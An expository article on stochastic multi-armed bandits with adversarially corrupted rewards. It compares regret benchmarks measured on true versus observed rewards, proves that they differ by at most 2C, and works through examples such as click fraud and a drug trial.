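# Regret benchmarks under corruption: true rewards versus observed corrupted rewards

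## Bandits, regret and corrupted rewards

The multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner plays for T rounds and in each round picks one of K options, called arms. It receives that arm's reward, a number between 0 and 1, but does not find out what the other arms would have given. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler choosing which machine to play next. Thompson first studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. Its best-known uses are now online, and *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári) lists ad placement, news recommendation and dynamic pricing among the uses of bandit algorithms at major technology companies.

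In ad placement, a website has K advertisements and space for one. Each visitor is a round, each advertisement is an arm, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. Visitors click on advertisement a with an unknown probability μ(a), which is the arm's mean reward. The largest of these means is μ*. The gap of an arm, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is the average reward the site loses each time it shows advertisement a instead of the best one.

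The site can learn an advertisement's click rate only by showing it. Showing one that has done badly so far is called exploration, and it will probably lose clicks. Exploitation means showing whichever advertisement looks best at the moment, which risks dropping the best one for good after an unlucky start. Every bandit algorithm is a compromise between the two. Reinforcement learning is the wider problem in which actions also change the situation the learner faces next, and a policy (a rule for choosing actions) replaces the single arm.

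### Regret

Regret is the total reward the best single arm would have collected over T rounds, minus the learner's own total. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, describe it as a measure of what the learner loses by not knowing the best arm. The best single arm is called the comparator. Because the comparator stays fixed for all T rounds, a learner that switches arms at the right times can collect more than it does and have negative regret.

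Rewards are random, which leaves "the best arm" with two possible meanings. Let rₜ(a) be the reward of arm a in round t, and aₜ the arm the learner plays. Realized regret uses the rewards that actually occurred and picks the best arm in hindsight:

realized regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Pseudo-regret takes averages first and picks the best arm afterwards:

pseudo-regret = maxₐ E[ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ) ]

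The difference shows up even in a single round. Suppose the site has two advertisements, and a visitor would click on each with probability ½, independently of the other.

- Pseudo-regret: ½ − ½ = 0, whichever advertisement the site shows.
- Expected realized regret: ¾ − ½ = ¼, because with probability ¾ at least one of the two would have got a click.

Better knowledge of the click rates would not have helped the site. The ¼ is due to luck, which favors the comparator because it is chosen in hindsight. An example in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) extends this to K equally good arms over T rounds. Pseudo-regret stays at 0, while expected realized regret grows like √(½ T ln K) when K and T are large, because the comparator is the best of K random totals and the learner has only one.

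Pseudo-regret is never larger than expected realized regret, so a bound on pseudo-regret is a weaker result. Researchers still prefer it when reward distributions are fixed, because random fluctuations alone add a term of order √T to realized regret, which would hide the much slower growth that a good learner can achieve. Pseudo-regret is also easier to bound in that setting. It equals the sum over all arms a of the gap Δ(a) times the expected number of times the learner plays a, so one only has to bound the expected number of plays of each suboptimal arm.

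### Stochastic and adversarial bandits

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution, and rewards are drawn independently from it. The best possible pseudo-regret is then of order log T / Δ for each inferior arm with gap Δ. To distinguish such an arm from the best one reliably enough for a game of T rounds, the learner must play it on the order of log T / Δ² times. Each of those plays adds Δ to the regret on average, for a total of order log T / Δ. Smaller gaps therefore lead to more regret, because each mistake adds less but the learner has to make many more of them.

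The standard algorithm here is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). In every round, it adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward so far and plays the arm with the highest total. The margin for an arm shrinks the more that arm is played. The textbook's version has pseudo-regret of at most 6 ln T / Δ(a) for each inferior arm, plus a small constant. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically with T for any learner that does reasonably well on every problem of this kind.

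In an adversarial bandit, an adversary, rather than a distribution, assigns each arm a reward between 0 and 1 in every round. It can use any method, including one designed to hurt the learner. If the learner follows a deterministic rule, the adversary can predict each choice and put a 0 on the arm about to be played and a 1 on another arm. If it splits the 1s between just two arms, one of them collects at least T/2 while the learner collects nothing. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use this construction to explain why the learner has to randomize.

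Exp3, the standard randomized algorithm, draws each arm with a probability that falls exponentially in the arm's estimated total loss, where a loss is one minus a reward. It estimates this total by summing the arm's observed losses, each divided by the probability of playing the arm in that round. Its pseudo-regret is at most √(2KT ln K) against any adversary. No algorithm can guarantee less than a constant times √(KT). The proof uses a game in which one arm is better than the rest by about √(K/T). Some arm gets at most T/K plays, too few to detect an advantage of that size, so a learner can miss the good arm for most of the game and lose about T × √(K/T) = √(KT).

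That hard case is itself a stochastic bandit. The logarithmic and square-root rates are compatible because the logarithmic rate assumes a constant gap, while the square-root rate allows the gap to shrink as the game gets longer. For two advertisements whose click rates differ by a fixed 0.1, the UCB bound is about 829 lost clicks over a million visitors, and the Exp3 bound is about 1,665. Over a hundred million visitors, the UCB bound rises only to about 1,106, while the Exp3 bound reaches about 16,650.

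### Stochastic rewards with some tampering

Neither model fits a site with mostly honest visitors and a few dishonest ones. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from the example of click fraud. An advertiser's competitor runs a bot that repeatedly makes searches that bring up the advertiser's ad but never clicks on it. The ad's click rate appears to fall, and the learning algorithm moves traffic to the competitor.

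Stochastic algorithms are easily misled by this kind of corruption because they base most of their decisions on a small number of early observations. Active arm elimination, a relative of UCB, plays the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average has fallen clearly behind. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting the first rounds, on the order of log T of them, is enough to get the best arm dropped, after which regret grows in proportion to T. UCB's weakness still motivates new work. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) describes UCB-type methods as intrinsically brittle under corruption and analyses a regularized form of Exp3 as an alternative. Exp3 itself would withstand the bot, but its regret grows with the square root of T even when nearly all of the visitors are genuine.

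Lykouris and colleagues therefore put a limited adversary into a stochastic bandit. Each round t runs as follows.

1. The learner fixes a probability distribution over the K arms.
2. Every arm draws a true reward rₜ(a) from its own fixed distribution.
3. The adversary looks at all the true rewards, and at everything that happened in earlier rounds, and replaces them with observed rewards r̃ₜ(a), also between 0 and 1. It may leave some or all of them as they were.
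4. The learner draws an arm aₜ from the distribution it fixed in step 1 and sees r̃ₜ(aₜ). It sees neither the true reward nor the rewards of the other arms.

In the click-fraud case, the true reward is whether an ordinary visitor would have clicked, and the observed reward is the 0 that the bot produces instead.

The order of the steps matters because the adversary acts knowing the probabilities but not which arm will come up, so it may spend effort on an arm that the learner doesn't play. This protects only a learner that randomizes. If the distribution in step 1 puts all its weight on one arm, as UCB's does, the adversary knows the choice in advance. A bot that saw which advertisement appeared before deciding what to do would be a more dangerous opponent. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) calls that kind of corruption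 "strong" and the kind in the four steps above "weak". Strong corruption is also called targeted corruption.

The corruption level C measures how much tampering took place. For each round, take the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward, then add these up over the rounds:

C = Σₜ maxₐ |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)|

Here is a five-round game with two advertisements, A and B, in which the bot works against A for the first four rounds.

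| Round | True reward of A | True reward of B | Observed reward of A | Observed reward of B | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | C = 3 |

Round 2 adds nothing to C, although the bot was active, because an ordinary visitor would not have clicked on A anyway. C does not depend on which advertisement the site showed. If it showed B in round 1, the bot's change to A still counts, even though the site never observed it. The formula takes the largest change in a round, not the sum over arms, so suppressing the clicks on both advertisements in round 3 would still have added only 1.

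Definitions of C vary slightly between papers. Lykouris and colleagues mainly define C as an upper bound on the total tampering that holds however the random draws turn out. They also give a version of their result with a separate total for each arm (here 3 for A and 0 for B), in which the loss from an inferior arm depends only on the tampering with that arm and with the best one. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) uses the same sum but defines C as the tampering that actually occurred, so C is random. In one place it instead counts the rounds in which the adversary changed anything. With clicks, the count equals the sum because a reward of 0 or 1 can only change by 1. If rewards can also fall between 0 and 1, many tiny changes give a large count but a small sum.

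At C = 0 the model is an ordinary stochastic bandit. Each round adds at most 1 to C, so C is at most T, and an adversary with a budget of T can choose any rewards, as in the adversarial bandit. The most interesting cases are mostly in between, where C is well above zero but small relative to T.

In an ordinary bandit, the learner observes the reward it earns, so regret is unambiguous. Under corruption, the observed and true rewards can differ, so a definition of regret has to specify which it uses. In the table, advertisement A is better by true rewards, with 4 clicks to B's 2, but B is better by observed rewards, with 2 clicks to A's 1. A site that always showed B would have chosen the best arm by observed rewards and the worst by true rewards.

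The first papers on the model define regret differently. Lykouris and colleagues let the learner earn the observed reward and measure regret with it, though they remark that corrupted rewards should not count in applications such as spam. Gupta and colleagues instead add up the true gaps of the arms the learner played. Both groups call the result regret and bound it in terms of C.

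## The possible benchmarks and how far apart they can be

In the five-round game, a site that always shows advertisement B has regret 2 on true rewards and regret 0 on observed rewards.

A benchmark consists of a comparator and the rewards used to calculate the comparator's total and the learner's. These two parts are not independent, because switching from true to observed rewards can also change which arm is best, as it does here.

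### Five formulas

As before, r denotes the true rewards and r̃ the observed rewards. The best arm under the true rewards is a*, with mean μ*.

**True-mean pseudo-regret** is the measure that Gupta and colleagues use for their main result:

Σₜ [μ* − μ(aₜ)]

This formula uses the true means of the arms the learner played, not individual rewards. Corruption can therefore raise its value only by misleading the learner into playing worse arms. The sum is still random because the learner's choices are random and the formula does not take an expectation. Its expectation is the ordinary pseudo-regret of a stochastic bandit.

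**Realized regret on true rewards** is the realized regret of an ordinary bandit, computed from the rewards before any tampering:

maxₐ Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)]

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) use this as their main definition in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. Papers differ in their terminology, though. Di and Gu also refer to realized regret on clean rewards, but their clean rewards exclude the random noise. If the expected rewards stay fixed over time, their formula becomes the sum of true gaps that Gupta and colleagues call pseudo-regret.

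**Realized regret on observed rewards** is the main definition of Lykouris and colleagues:

maxₐ Σₜ [r̃ₜ(a) − r̃ₜ(aₜ)]

*Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) uses the pseudo-regret version of this measure to analyze the algorithm of the same name. The algorithm achieves the best possible rates on both stochastic and adversarial bandits without prior information about which type it is run on. The paper uses losses instead of rewards, which leaves regret unchanged.

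**Regret against the truly best arm on observed rewards** mixes the two worlds. Its comparator comes from the true means and its totals from the observed rewards:

Σₜ [r̃ₜ(a*) − r̃ₜ(aₜ)]

The mixed version appears mostly in proofs. Observed-reward regret takes its maximum over a set of arms that includes a*, so the mixed version is never larger. Zimmert and Seldin use this step, and they note that their assumption of a single best arm applies only before the corruption. Afterwards, several arms may tie for best, or a different arm may be best.

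**Uncorrupted-round regret** is an alternative that Gupta and colleagues discuss after their main result. It leaves out every round in which the adversary changed something:

maxₐ Σ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)], summed over the rounds that the adversary left alone

True and observed rewards agree in those rounds, so it makes no difference which of them the formula uses.

All five formulas use what another arm would have collected under the changes the adversary actually made. Policy regret is different because it lets the adversary respond to the comparator's play.

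### One attack, several scores

Suppose arm A's true reward is 0.8 in every round and arm B's is 0.5, for T = 10,000 rounds. Because the rewards are constant, realized regret and pseudo-regret coincide. In each of the first 1,000 rounds, the adversary changes A's observed reward to 0 and leaves B's unchanged. The largest change in each of those rounds is 0.8, so C = 800.

A's true rewards total 8,000 and its observed rewards total 7,200. B's rewards total 5,000 in both cases. A is therefore the comparator under every benchmark, and only the scores differ. Here are three learners.

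| | Always A | B for 1,000 rounds, then A | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 8,000 | 7,700 | 5,000 |
| Observed total | 7,200 | 7,700 | 5,000 |
| True-reward regret | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Observed-reward regret | 0 | −500 | 2,200 |
| Regret against the truly best arm, observed rewards | 0 | −500 | 2,200 |
| Uncorrupted-round regret | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |

The middle learner does roughly what a good algorithm would do here: it switches to B when A's observed reward drops to 0 and returns once A recovers. On true rewards, it gave up 0.3 in each of 1,000 rounds, for a regret of 300. On observed rewards, it collected 0.5 in each of those rounds while the best fixed arm collected 0, so it finishes 500 ahead of that arm. The learner that always plays A therefore ranks first on true-reward regret, while the switching learner ranks first on observed-reward regret. Which of them did better depends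 on whether A's rewards in those rounds were actually 0 or only appeared to be.

Uncorrupted-round regret is 0 for both, because they differ only in rounds that it leaves out.

If the adversary continues for 4,000 rounds, then C = 3,200 and A's observed total falls to 4,800. That is below B's 5,000, so B becomes the comparator on observed rewards.

| | Always A | B for 4,000 rounds, then A | Always B |
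|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 8,000 | 6,800 | 5,000 |
| Observed total | 4,800 | 6,800 | 5,000 |
| True-reward regret | 0 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Observed-reward regret | 200 | −1,800 | 0 |
| Regret against the truly best arm, observed rewards | 0 | −2,000 | −200 |
| Uncorrupted-round regret | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

A learner that always plays B now has observed-reward regret 0, while one that always plays A, the better arm, has observed-reward regret 200. The mixed benchmark keeps A as the comparator, but the always-B learner has negative regret under it because B collected more observed reward than A.

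The true totals differ by ΔT = 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, so an adversary that only lowers A's rewards needs C above 3,000 to change the comparator, which here means showing 0 for A in more than 3,750 rounds. An adversary that moves both arms needs only half as much corruption. If it lowers A by 0.5 and raises B by 0.5 in a round, the difference between them shrinks by 1 while C grows by only 0.5. After 3,000 such rounds, C = 1,500 and both arms have an observed total of 6,500. In general, the truly best arm also has the highest observed total as long as C is below ΔT/2, where Δ is the smallest gap. If the gap is constant and C grows more slowly than T, the true and observed comparators are the same arm once T is large enough, and the two scores differ only because one uses true rewards and the other uses observed rewards.

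Uncorrupted-round regret works well in this example partly because the rewards are constant. When rewards are clicks, the adversary sees which visitors would have clicked and leaves the other rounds alone. In the five-round game it altered rounds 1, 3 and 4, in each of which A would have got a click. Leaving those rounds out removes three of A's four clicks and keeps its only failure, so A and B tie with one click each, although A wins 4 to 2 over all five rounds.

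Uncorrupted-round regret is also uninformative when the adversary alters every round slightly. If the adversary moves one arm's reward by 0.001 in all 10,000 rounds, C is only 10, but no uncorrupted rounds remain, so every learner has regret 0 by this measure. Gupta and colleagues discuss this benchmark with C defined instead as the number of altered rounds, which avoids this problem. Under that definition, true-reward regret and uncorrupted-round regret differ by at most C, because each omitted round can contribute at most 1 in either direction.

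### Why true-reward and observed-reward regret differ by at most 2C

The proof is short. Fix an arm a as the comparator and subtract the learner's true-reward regret against a from its observed-reward regret against a. Rearranged, the difference is

Σₜ [r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)] − Σₜ [r̃ₜ(aₜ) − rₜ(aₜ)]

The first sum is how much the corruption changed the comparator's total, and the second is how much it changed the learner's. In any round, neither term can exceed, in absolute value, the largest change the adversary made to any arm. Each sum therefore lies between −C and C, and their difference lies between −2C and 2C.

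It remains to let each benchmark choose its own comparator. Let a be the best arm on true rewards. True-reward regret is the learner's regret against a, which is at most 2C more than its observed-reward regret against the same arm. That in turn is at most its observed-reward regret against the best observed arm. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the other direction:

| true-reward regret − observed-reward regret | ≤ 2C

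Taking expectations gives the same inequality for pseudo-regret, with C replaced by its expected value if the corruption is random. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, write out a version of this proof for the truly best action. Wang and colleagues state the 2C bound for realized regret, and Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, states it for pseudo-regret.

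In a round where the learner plays the comparator, the two terms in the formula are equal and cancel, however large the corruption. In the first example, the learner that always plays A is exposed to the whole attack and has regret 0 on both scores. For the learner that plays B during the attack, the two scores differ by 800, which is C rather than 2C because the adversary changed only A's rewards.

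To reach 2C, the adversary must move the rewards of the comparator and the learner's arm by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the learner again plays B for 1,000 rounds and then A, and the adversary shows 0.3 for A and 1 for B in those first 1,000 rounds. Both arms then move by 0.5, so C = 500.

- True rewards: the learner collects 7,700 and A collects 8,000, so regret is 300.
- Observed rewards: the learner collects 8,200 and A collects 7,500, so regret is −700.

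The difference is 1,000, exactly 2C. Observed-reward regret can also be the larger of the two. If both arms give a true reward of 0.5 and the adversary shows 0 for A and 1 for B in 1,000 rounds, C is again 500. A learner that always plays A has true-reward regret 0 and observed-reward regret 1,000.

This appears to contradict Lykouris and colleagues, who remark that the learner's performance on corrupted and on uncorrupted rewards differs by at most C. Their remark is correct for a single total, but regret is the difference between two totals, and the changes in them can add up. In the second-to-last case, the learner's total rises by 500, from 7,700 to 8,200, while A's total falls by 500, from 8,000 to 7,500. The factor of two doesn't matter for the guarantee that Lykouris and colleagues prove, because that guarantee already grows at least in proportion to C.

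Sometimes the two definitions of regret differ in only one of the totals, so a single C bounds the gap between them, up to a constant factor. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) studies a learner that watches an agent make choices and tries to infer the agent's objective. Here C counts the rounds in which the agent's choice was not optimal. The learner's total is the same under both definitions, but one compares it with the agent's actual choices and the other with the optimal choices. Regret against the optimal choices is therefore at most C larger than regret against the actual ones, up to a constant factor.

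The inequality is useful only if C is small enough. *CRIMED* (2023) allows random corruption of unbounded size, such as a faulty sensor that occasionally reports a value in the millions. A single bad reading can make 2C larger than any regret the learner could have on true rewards, and the observed-reward regret then gives no information about the true one. The paper defines regret on the uncorrupted rewards, as the best arm's true mean minus the uncorrupted reward that the learner's arm produced, summed over rounds, so corruption affects regret only by changing the learner's choices.

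### What a conversion costs

By the 2C inequality, adding 2C to any bound on one kind of regret gives a bound on the other. Whether the extra 2C matters depends on how the original bound grows with C.

If a regret bound already contains a term of order C, switching between true and observed rewards loses only a constant factor. Gupta and colleagues can therefore carry their results over from true to observed rewards. Wang and colleagues can use true rewards without treating the two cases separately, because most of their bounds grow at least linearly in C.

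If the bound grows more slowly than C, the added 2C can be much larger than everything else in it. Ito works this out for prediction with expert advice, a relative of the bandit problem in which the learner sees the rewards of all N actions after each round, not only of the one it chose. Two results were available for the same family of algorithms. Amir and colleagues had proved a bound on true-reward regret of order

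log N / Δ + C

and Ito proved a bound on observed-reward regret of order

log N / Δ + √(C log N / Δ)

Here Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best. The square root comes from bounding regret directly on the observed rewards, instead of first bounding it on the true rewards.

Ito's bound for observed rewards implies the bound of Amir and colleagues for true rewards. The square root of a product is at most the average of its factors, so √(C log N / Δ) is at most half of C plus half of log N / Δ. Ito's bound is therefore at most of order log N / Δ + C. Switching to true rewards adds 2C to the bound, which is still of that order.

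The inequality cannot recover the square-root bound on observed-reward regret from the true-reward bound, because adding 2C to log N / Δ + C gives a bound that is still linear in C. For example, if log N / Δ = 10 and C = 1,000, Ito's bound on observed-reward regret is 10 + √10,000 = 110, ignoring constant factors. Converting it to true rewards gives 2,110, and converting that back gives 4,110, even though the learner and the rewards are the same.

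A cleverer conversion than this inequality would not recover the square root, because a learner can satisfy the true-reward bound and violate the observed-reward one. In the earlier example, with A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, suppose the adversary lowers both arms by 0.5 in 2,000 rounds, so that C = 1,000. The difference between the arms stays the same in every round, so the two kinds of regret are equal for every learner. A learner that plays B 3,000 times has regret 900 by both measures. With N = 2, log N / Δ is about 2.3, so the true-reward bound is about 1,002 and the observed-reward bound is about 50. The learner meets the true-reward bound but far exceeds the observed-reward one.

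Ito concludes that the square-root bound is properly stronger, but also notes that the linear bound is the best possible for regret on true rewards. Both can hold because the two bounds use different definitions of regret. He lists them together in his comparison of earlier results and notes the difference in a footnote. Without the footnote, it would look as if his analysis had reduced the dependence on corruption from C to √C for the same kind of regret.

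### Converting inside a proof

Amir and colleagues' proof of their simplest result shows where the 2C can enter an argument. Their algorithm is multiplicative weights, which works like Exp3 but receives every action's loss, so it doesn't need to estimate losses. The parameter η sets how quickly its probabilities react to losses. R denotes the expected pseudo-regret on true losses. The proof has four steps.

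1. A standard result bounds the learner's regret on the observed losses, against the truly best action, by log N / η plus η times a sum of squares. In each round the learner's possible actions contribute to that sum the square of their observed difference from the best action, weighted by the probability of playing them.
2. Converting the left-hand side from observed to true losses adds 2C.
3. Each squared difference is at most 1, and each inferior action is truly worse by at least Δ. The sum of squares is therefore at most R / Δ on average.
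4. Together these give R ≤ log N / η + 2C + (η / Δ) R. Setting η = Δ/2 makes the last term R/2, and moving it to the left gives R ≤ 4 log N / Δ + 4C.

Solving for R in the last step doubles the 2C and the other remaining terms. Choosing η in this version requires knowledge of Δ. Amir and colleagues then prove a bound of the same order for a version that reduces η over time and requires no knowledge of Δ or C.

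Converting can also give a better result than working with true rewards from the beginning. In the bandit problem, Gupta and colleagues bound true-mean pseudo-regret directly, and their bound has a corruption term of order KC, where K is the number of arms. They show that this factor K is real for their algorithm. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order C, and leave the difference between C and KC as an open question. Zimmert and Seldin bound observed-reward pseudo-regret instead. With S for the sum of log T / Δ(a) over the inferior arms, their bound is of order

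S + √(S × C)

Adding 2C and simplifying the square root as above gives a bound of order S + C on true-reward pseudo-regret, with no K in front of C. For a site with 100 advertisements, the corruption term is about 100 times smaller than in the bound by Gupta and colleagues, constants aside, even though it comes from a theorem about regret on the corrupted rewards. The two results are not interchangeable, because the Tsallis-INF bound holds on average and requires a single truly best arm, while the one by Gupta and colleagues holds with high probability.

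Current work on linear bandits, where each action is a vector and its expected reward is a linear function of that vector, requires the same care. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) lets the adversary shift the hidden loss vector from round to round and computes regret from the shifted vectors. For finite action sets, its corruption term is of order √C, with a coefficient that depends on the gap. Di and Gu compute regret from the clean rewards, and their corruption term is of order dC, where d is the dimension of the vectors. Comparing √C with dC exaggerates the difference in sensitivity to corruption, because Zhao and Tan's guarantee also becomes linear in C when regret is measured on true losses. The remaining difference reflects the adversary as well as the algorithm, because Di and Gu allow strong corruption.

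### From pseudo-regret to realized regret

The last conversion accounts for luck, which can add a term of order √T to realized regret when several arms are nearly tied. This term is much smaller when the gaps between arms are clear. Gupta and colleagues show how to bound it for any algorithm whose true-mean pseudo-regret is at most B with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first step keeps the truly best arm as the comparator and replaces the means with the rewards that actually occurred. When the learner plays the best arm, its reward equals the comparator's, so only plays of inferior arms add randomness. There are at most B / Δ such plays, where Δ is the smallest gap. With probability 1 − δ, the sum of their independent fluctuations is at most of order √((B / Δ) ln(1/δ)).

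The comparator can also be the best arm in hindsight. An arm with gap Δ trails the best arm by ΔT on average, and chance can make up only about √(T ln(K/δ)) of that. So if Δ is larger than about √(ln(K/δ) / T), the best arm in hindsight is almost always the arm with the highest mean. In the two-arm example with T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that threshold is about 0.02, far below the gap of 0.3. If B = 100, then with probability about 97%, realized regret on true rewards exceeds pseudo-regret by no more than a few dozen.

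True-mean pseudo-regret and realized regret on observed rewards can differ for two reasons. Random variation in the rewards has a small effect when the gaps between arms are clear, and switching from true to observed rewards changes the regret by at most 2C.

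## Choosing a benchmark by asking where the corruption acts

The 2C inequality limits how far true-reward and observed-reward regret can differ, but it doesn't determine which to use. That choice depends on whether, in the application, the tampering changed the rewards the designer receives or only the rewards the learner observed.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two drugs, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. One day the log shows a 0 for a patient whom drug A would normally have cured. The patient may have recovered and a clerk typed the wrong digit, or the pharmacy may have supplied a spoiled batch and the patient stayed ill. In both cases the learner receives a 0 and C rises by 1. If the clerk made a mistake, only the measurement was corrupted and the patient is healthy, so regret should use the true reward. If the batch was spoiled, the corruption changed the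 outcome itself and the patient is still ill, so regret should use the observed reward.

Ito states this criterion for prediction with expert advice. If the adversary corrupts an expert's prediction itself, a player who follows that expert gets the corrupted prediction, and Ito recommends scoring the player on the losses after corruption. If the adversary corrupts only what the player observes, he recommends the losses before corruption. Suppose a website publishes the forecast of one of several weather services each day. If an intruder alters a service's forecast on its way to the website, readers get the altered forecast. If an intruder alters the website's table of past forecasting errors, the website may choose the wrong service tomorrow, but the forecast it published today is unaffected.

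The same test works for bandits.

1. Name the quantity that the designer wants to accumulate. It should exist outside the learner's log, like payments received or patients cured.
2. Take a tampered round and imagine that someone corrects the log the next morning. If nothing else needs repair, only the measurement was wrong. Use true rewards.
3. If the designer is still better or worse off after the correction, the outcome changed. Use observed rewards.
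4. If the round had no genuine outcome, for example because the visitor was a bot, leave it out.
5. If the tampering changed both the outcome and the record, split C into two parts and score on what the designer actually received.
6. Treat the comparator like the learner. If building work spoiled the learner's evenings at a restaurant, it would have spoiled the comparator's evenings there too.

| Case | Effect on the designer's reward | Regret to use |
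|---|---|---|
| Competitors post fake reviews of a restaurant | None: diners enjoy it as much as before | True rewards |
| Building work starts next door to the restaurant | Diners enjoy it less | Observed rewards |
| Spammers use fake accounts to make their emails look popular | None: real users are as uninterested as before | True rewards |
| A bot triggers an advertisement and does not click | No customer was there | Uncorrupted rounds only |
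| An irrational customer pays a very high price | The seller keeps the money | Observed rewards |

### Fake visitors and real disturbances

Lykouris and colleagues give both fake reviews and building work next door as examples of corruption on a platform that recommends restaurants. In their model, the learner receives the corrupted value "both as reward and feedback". This describes building work well, because the noise makes the diner's meal worse, but it doesn't describe fake reviews, which change the restaurant's rating without changing the food.

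Gupta and colleagues make this objection for click fraud and fake reviews. They call the corrupted rounds outliers and the others inliers, and argue that the designer wants to do well on the inliers and has no interest in rewards from the outliers. They conclude that realized regret on the corrupted rewards is arguably not the "correct" notion for these applications.

They also explain how an algorithm such as Exp3 can keep its square-root guarantee on observed rewards when much of the data is corrupted. On a hard instance, it offsets a large regret on the inliers with a large negative regret on the outliers. The earlier example with arm A at 0.8 and arm B at 0.5 shows why this is a problem for a website. A bot makes A's observed reward 0 in the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. Suppose the site shows B during the attack and for another 1,600 rounds after the bot leaves.

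- Observed rewards: the site gains 500 on A during the attack and loses 480 afterwards, so its regret is −20.
- True rewards: the site loses 0.3 in each of 2,600 rounds, so its regret is 780.

The site showed the worse advertisement to 1,600 genuine visitors and still finished ahead of the best fixed arm on observed rewards, because the 500 it gained on the bot's visits outweighed its losses on the real ones. Scoring on true rewards excludes the gains from the bot's visits, but every algorithm then incurs regret proportional to C in the worst case.

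True rewards don't fit bots perfectly either. In the model, the true reward in a bot's round is what an ordinary visitor would have done, but there was no ordinary visitor, so the site lost nothing by showing the bot the worse advertisement. Uncorrupted-round regret, which Gupta and colleagues propose for such cases, avoids this problem by leaving out the bots' rounds. In the example it is 480, the site's loss on genuine visitors.

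The definition should exclude rounds based on who visited, not on whether a reward changed. In the five-round game, excluding only the altered rounds made the two advertisements look equally good. Excluding all four of the bot's rounds, including round 2, where it changed nothing, leaves only round 5, in which A would get a click and B would not. One visitor is little evidence, but the selection is no longer biased against A. This approach works only if the site can recognize bots and the timing of their visits doesn't depend on what ordinary visitors would have done.

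The right benchmark can also depend on whose reward it measures. Some bots click on advertisements. If the platform charges the advertiser for those clicks and keeps the money, observed rewards correctly measure the platform's revenue. If the platform refunds the advertiser, the clicks add to the observed rewards but not to the revenue. An advertiser who wants customers gains nothing from a bot's click in either case.

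In *CRIMED*, corruption affects only what the learner observes. With a known probability ε below ½, the learner sees a draw from an arbitrary distribution instead of the reward it earned. The paper's motivating examples are contaminated payoff data in finance, outliers in clinical trials and fake users who distort product rankings.

### One algorithm scored both ways

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) proves a bound under each benchmark for the same algorithm. It studies players who learn by repeatedly playing a game. In the two-player zero-sum version, the row player has m options and the column player has n. In every round, each player chooses a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over its options. The row player should then see its utility vector, which lists the expected payoff of each of its options against the column player's current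 strategy, but the vector it sees may be corrupted.

The paper distinguishes two settings.

- In Setting I, the player's reward is the payoff of its strategy under the true utilities. Tsuchiya and colleagues consider this natural when a communication channel or some other outside factor distorts the information on its way to the player.
- In Setting II, the reward is the payoff under the observed utilities. This fits a game whose true payoffs change over time.

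In the terms used here, Setting I is corrupted measurement and Setting II is corrupted outcome.

Corruption can also enter through the player's own actions, when a player doesn't follow the strategy that its algorithm recommends. The paper therefore measures two quantities for each player. Write U for the corruption of the row player's observed utilities, which is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any entry. Write D for the row player's deviation, which is the sum over rounds of the total difference between the recommended and the played probabilities. The player's overall corruption level is then C₁ = 2D + 2U, and C₂ is the same quantity for the column player. Up to constant factors, the row player's regret is at most

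true utilities: √((log(mn) + C₁ + C₂) × log m) + C₁

observed utilities: √((log(mn) + C₁ + C₂) × log m) + D

In both bounds, another term can replace the square root if it is smaller. That term depends on how much the observed utilities change from one round to the next.

The corruption U of the observed utilities appears under the square root in both bounds. It also appears outside the root, through C₁, but only in the bound for true utilities. Suppose each player has 100 options, U = 1,000, and there is no other corruption. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 2,100 for true utilities and about 96 for observed utilities. Without any corruption, both are about 6.5.

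The proof shows where the difference comes from.

1. The algorithm chooses strategies on the assumption that the next utility vector will resemble the last one it saw, so its regret depends on how much the observed vectors change. Corruption makes them change more. This puts U under the square root, together with the column player's deviations and the movement of the column player's recommended strategy.
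2. In a zero-sum game, the two players' regrets on true utilities cannot add up to less than zero. This limits how much the recommended strategies can move over the whole game, to the order of log(mn) + C₁ + C₂.
3. Steps 1 and 2 bound the regret of the recommended strategies on observed utilities. Switching to the strategies that the player actually used adds D. Switching from observed to true utilities adds 2U.

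The two bounds differ only because the bound on observed utilities doesn't need the last of these conversions. The algorithm and the game are the same in both cases, so the larger bound doesn't mean that the player learned less.

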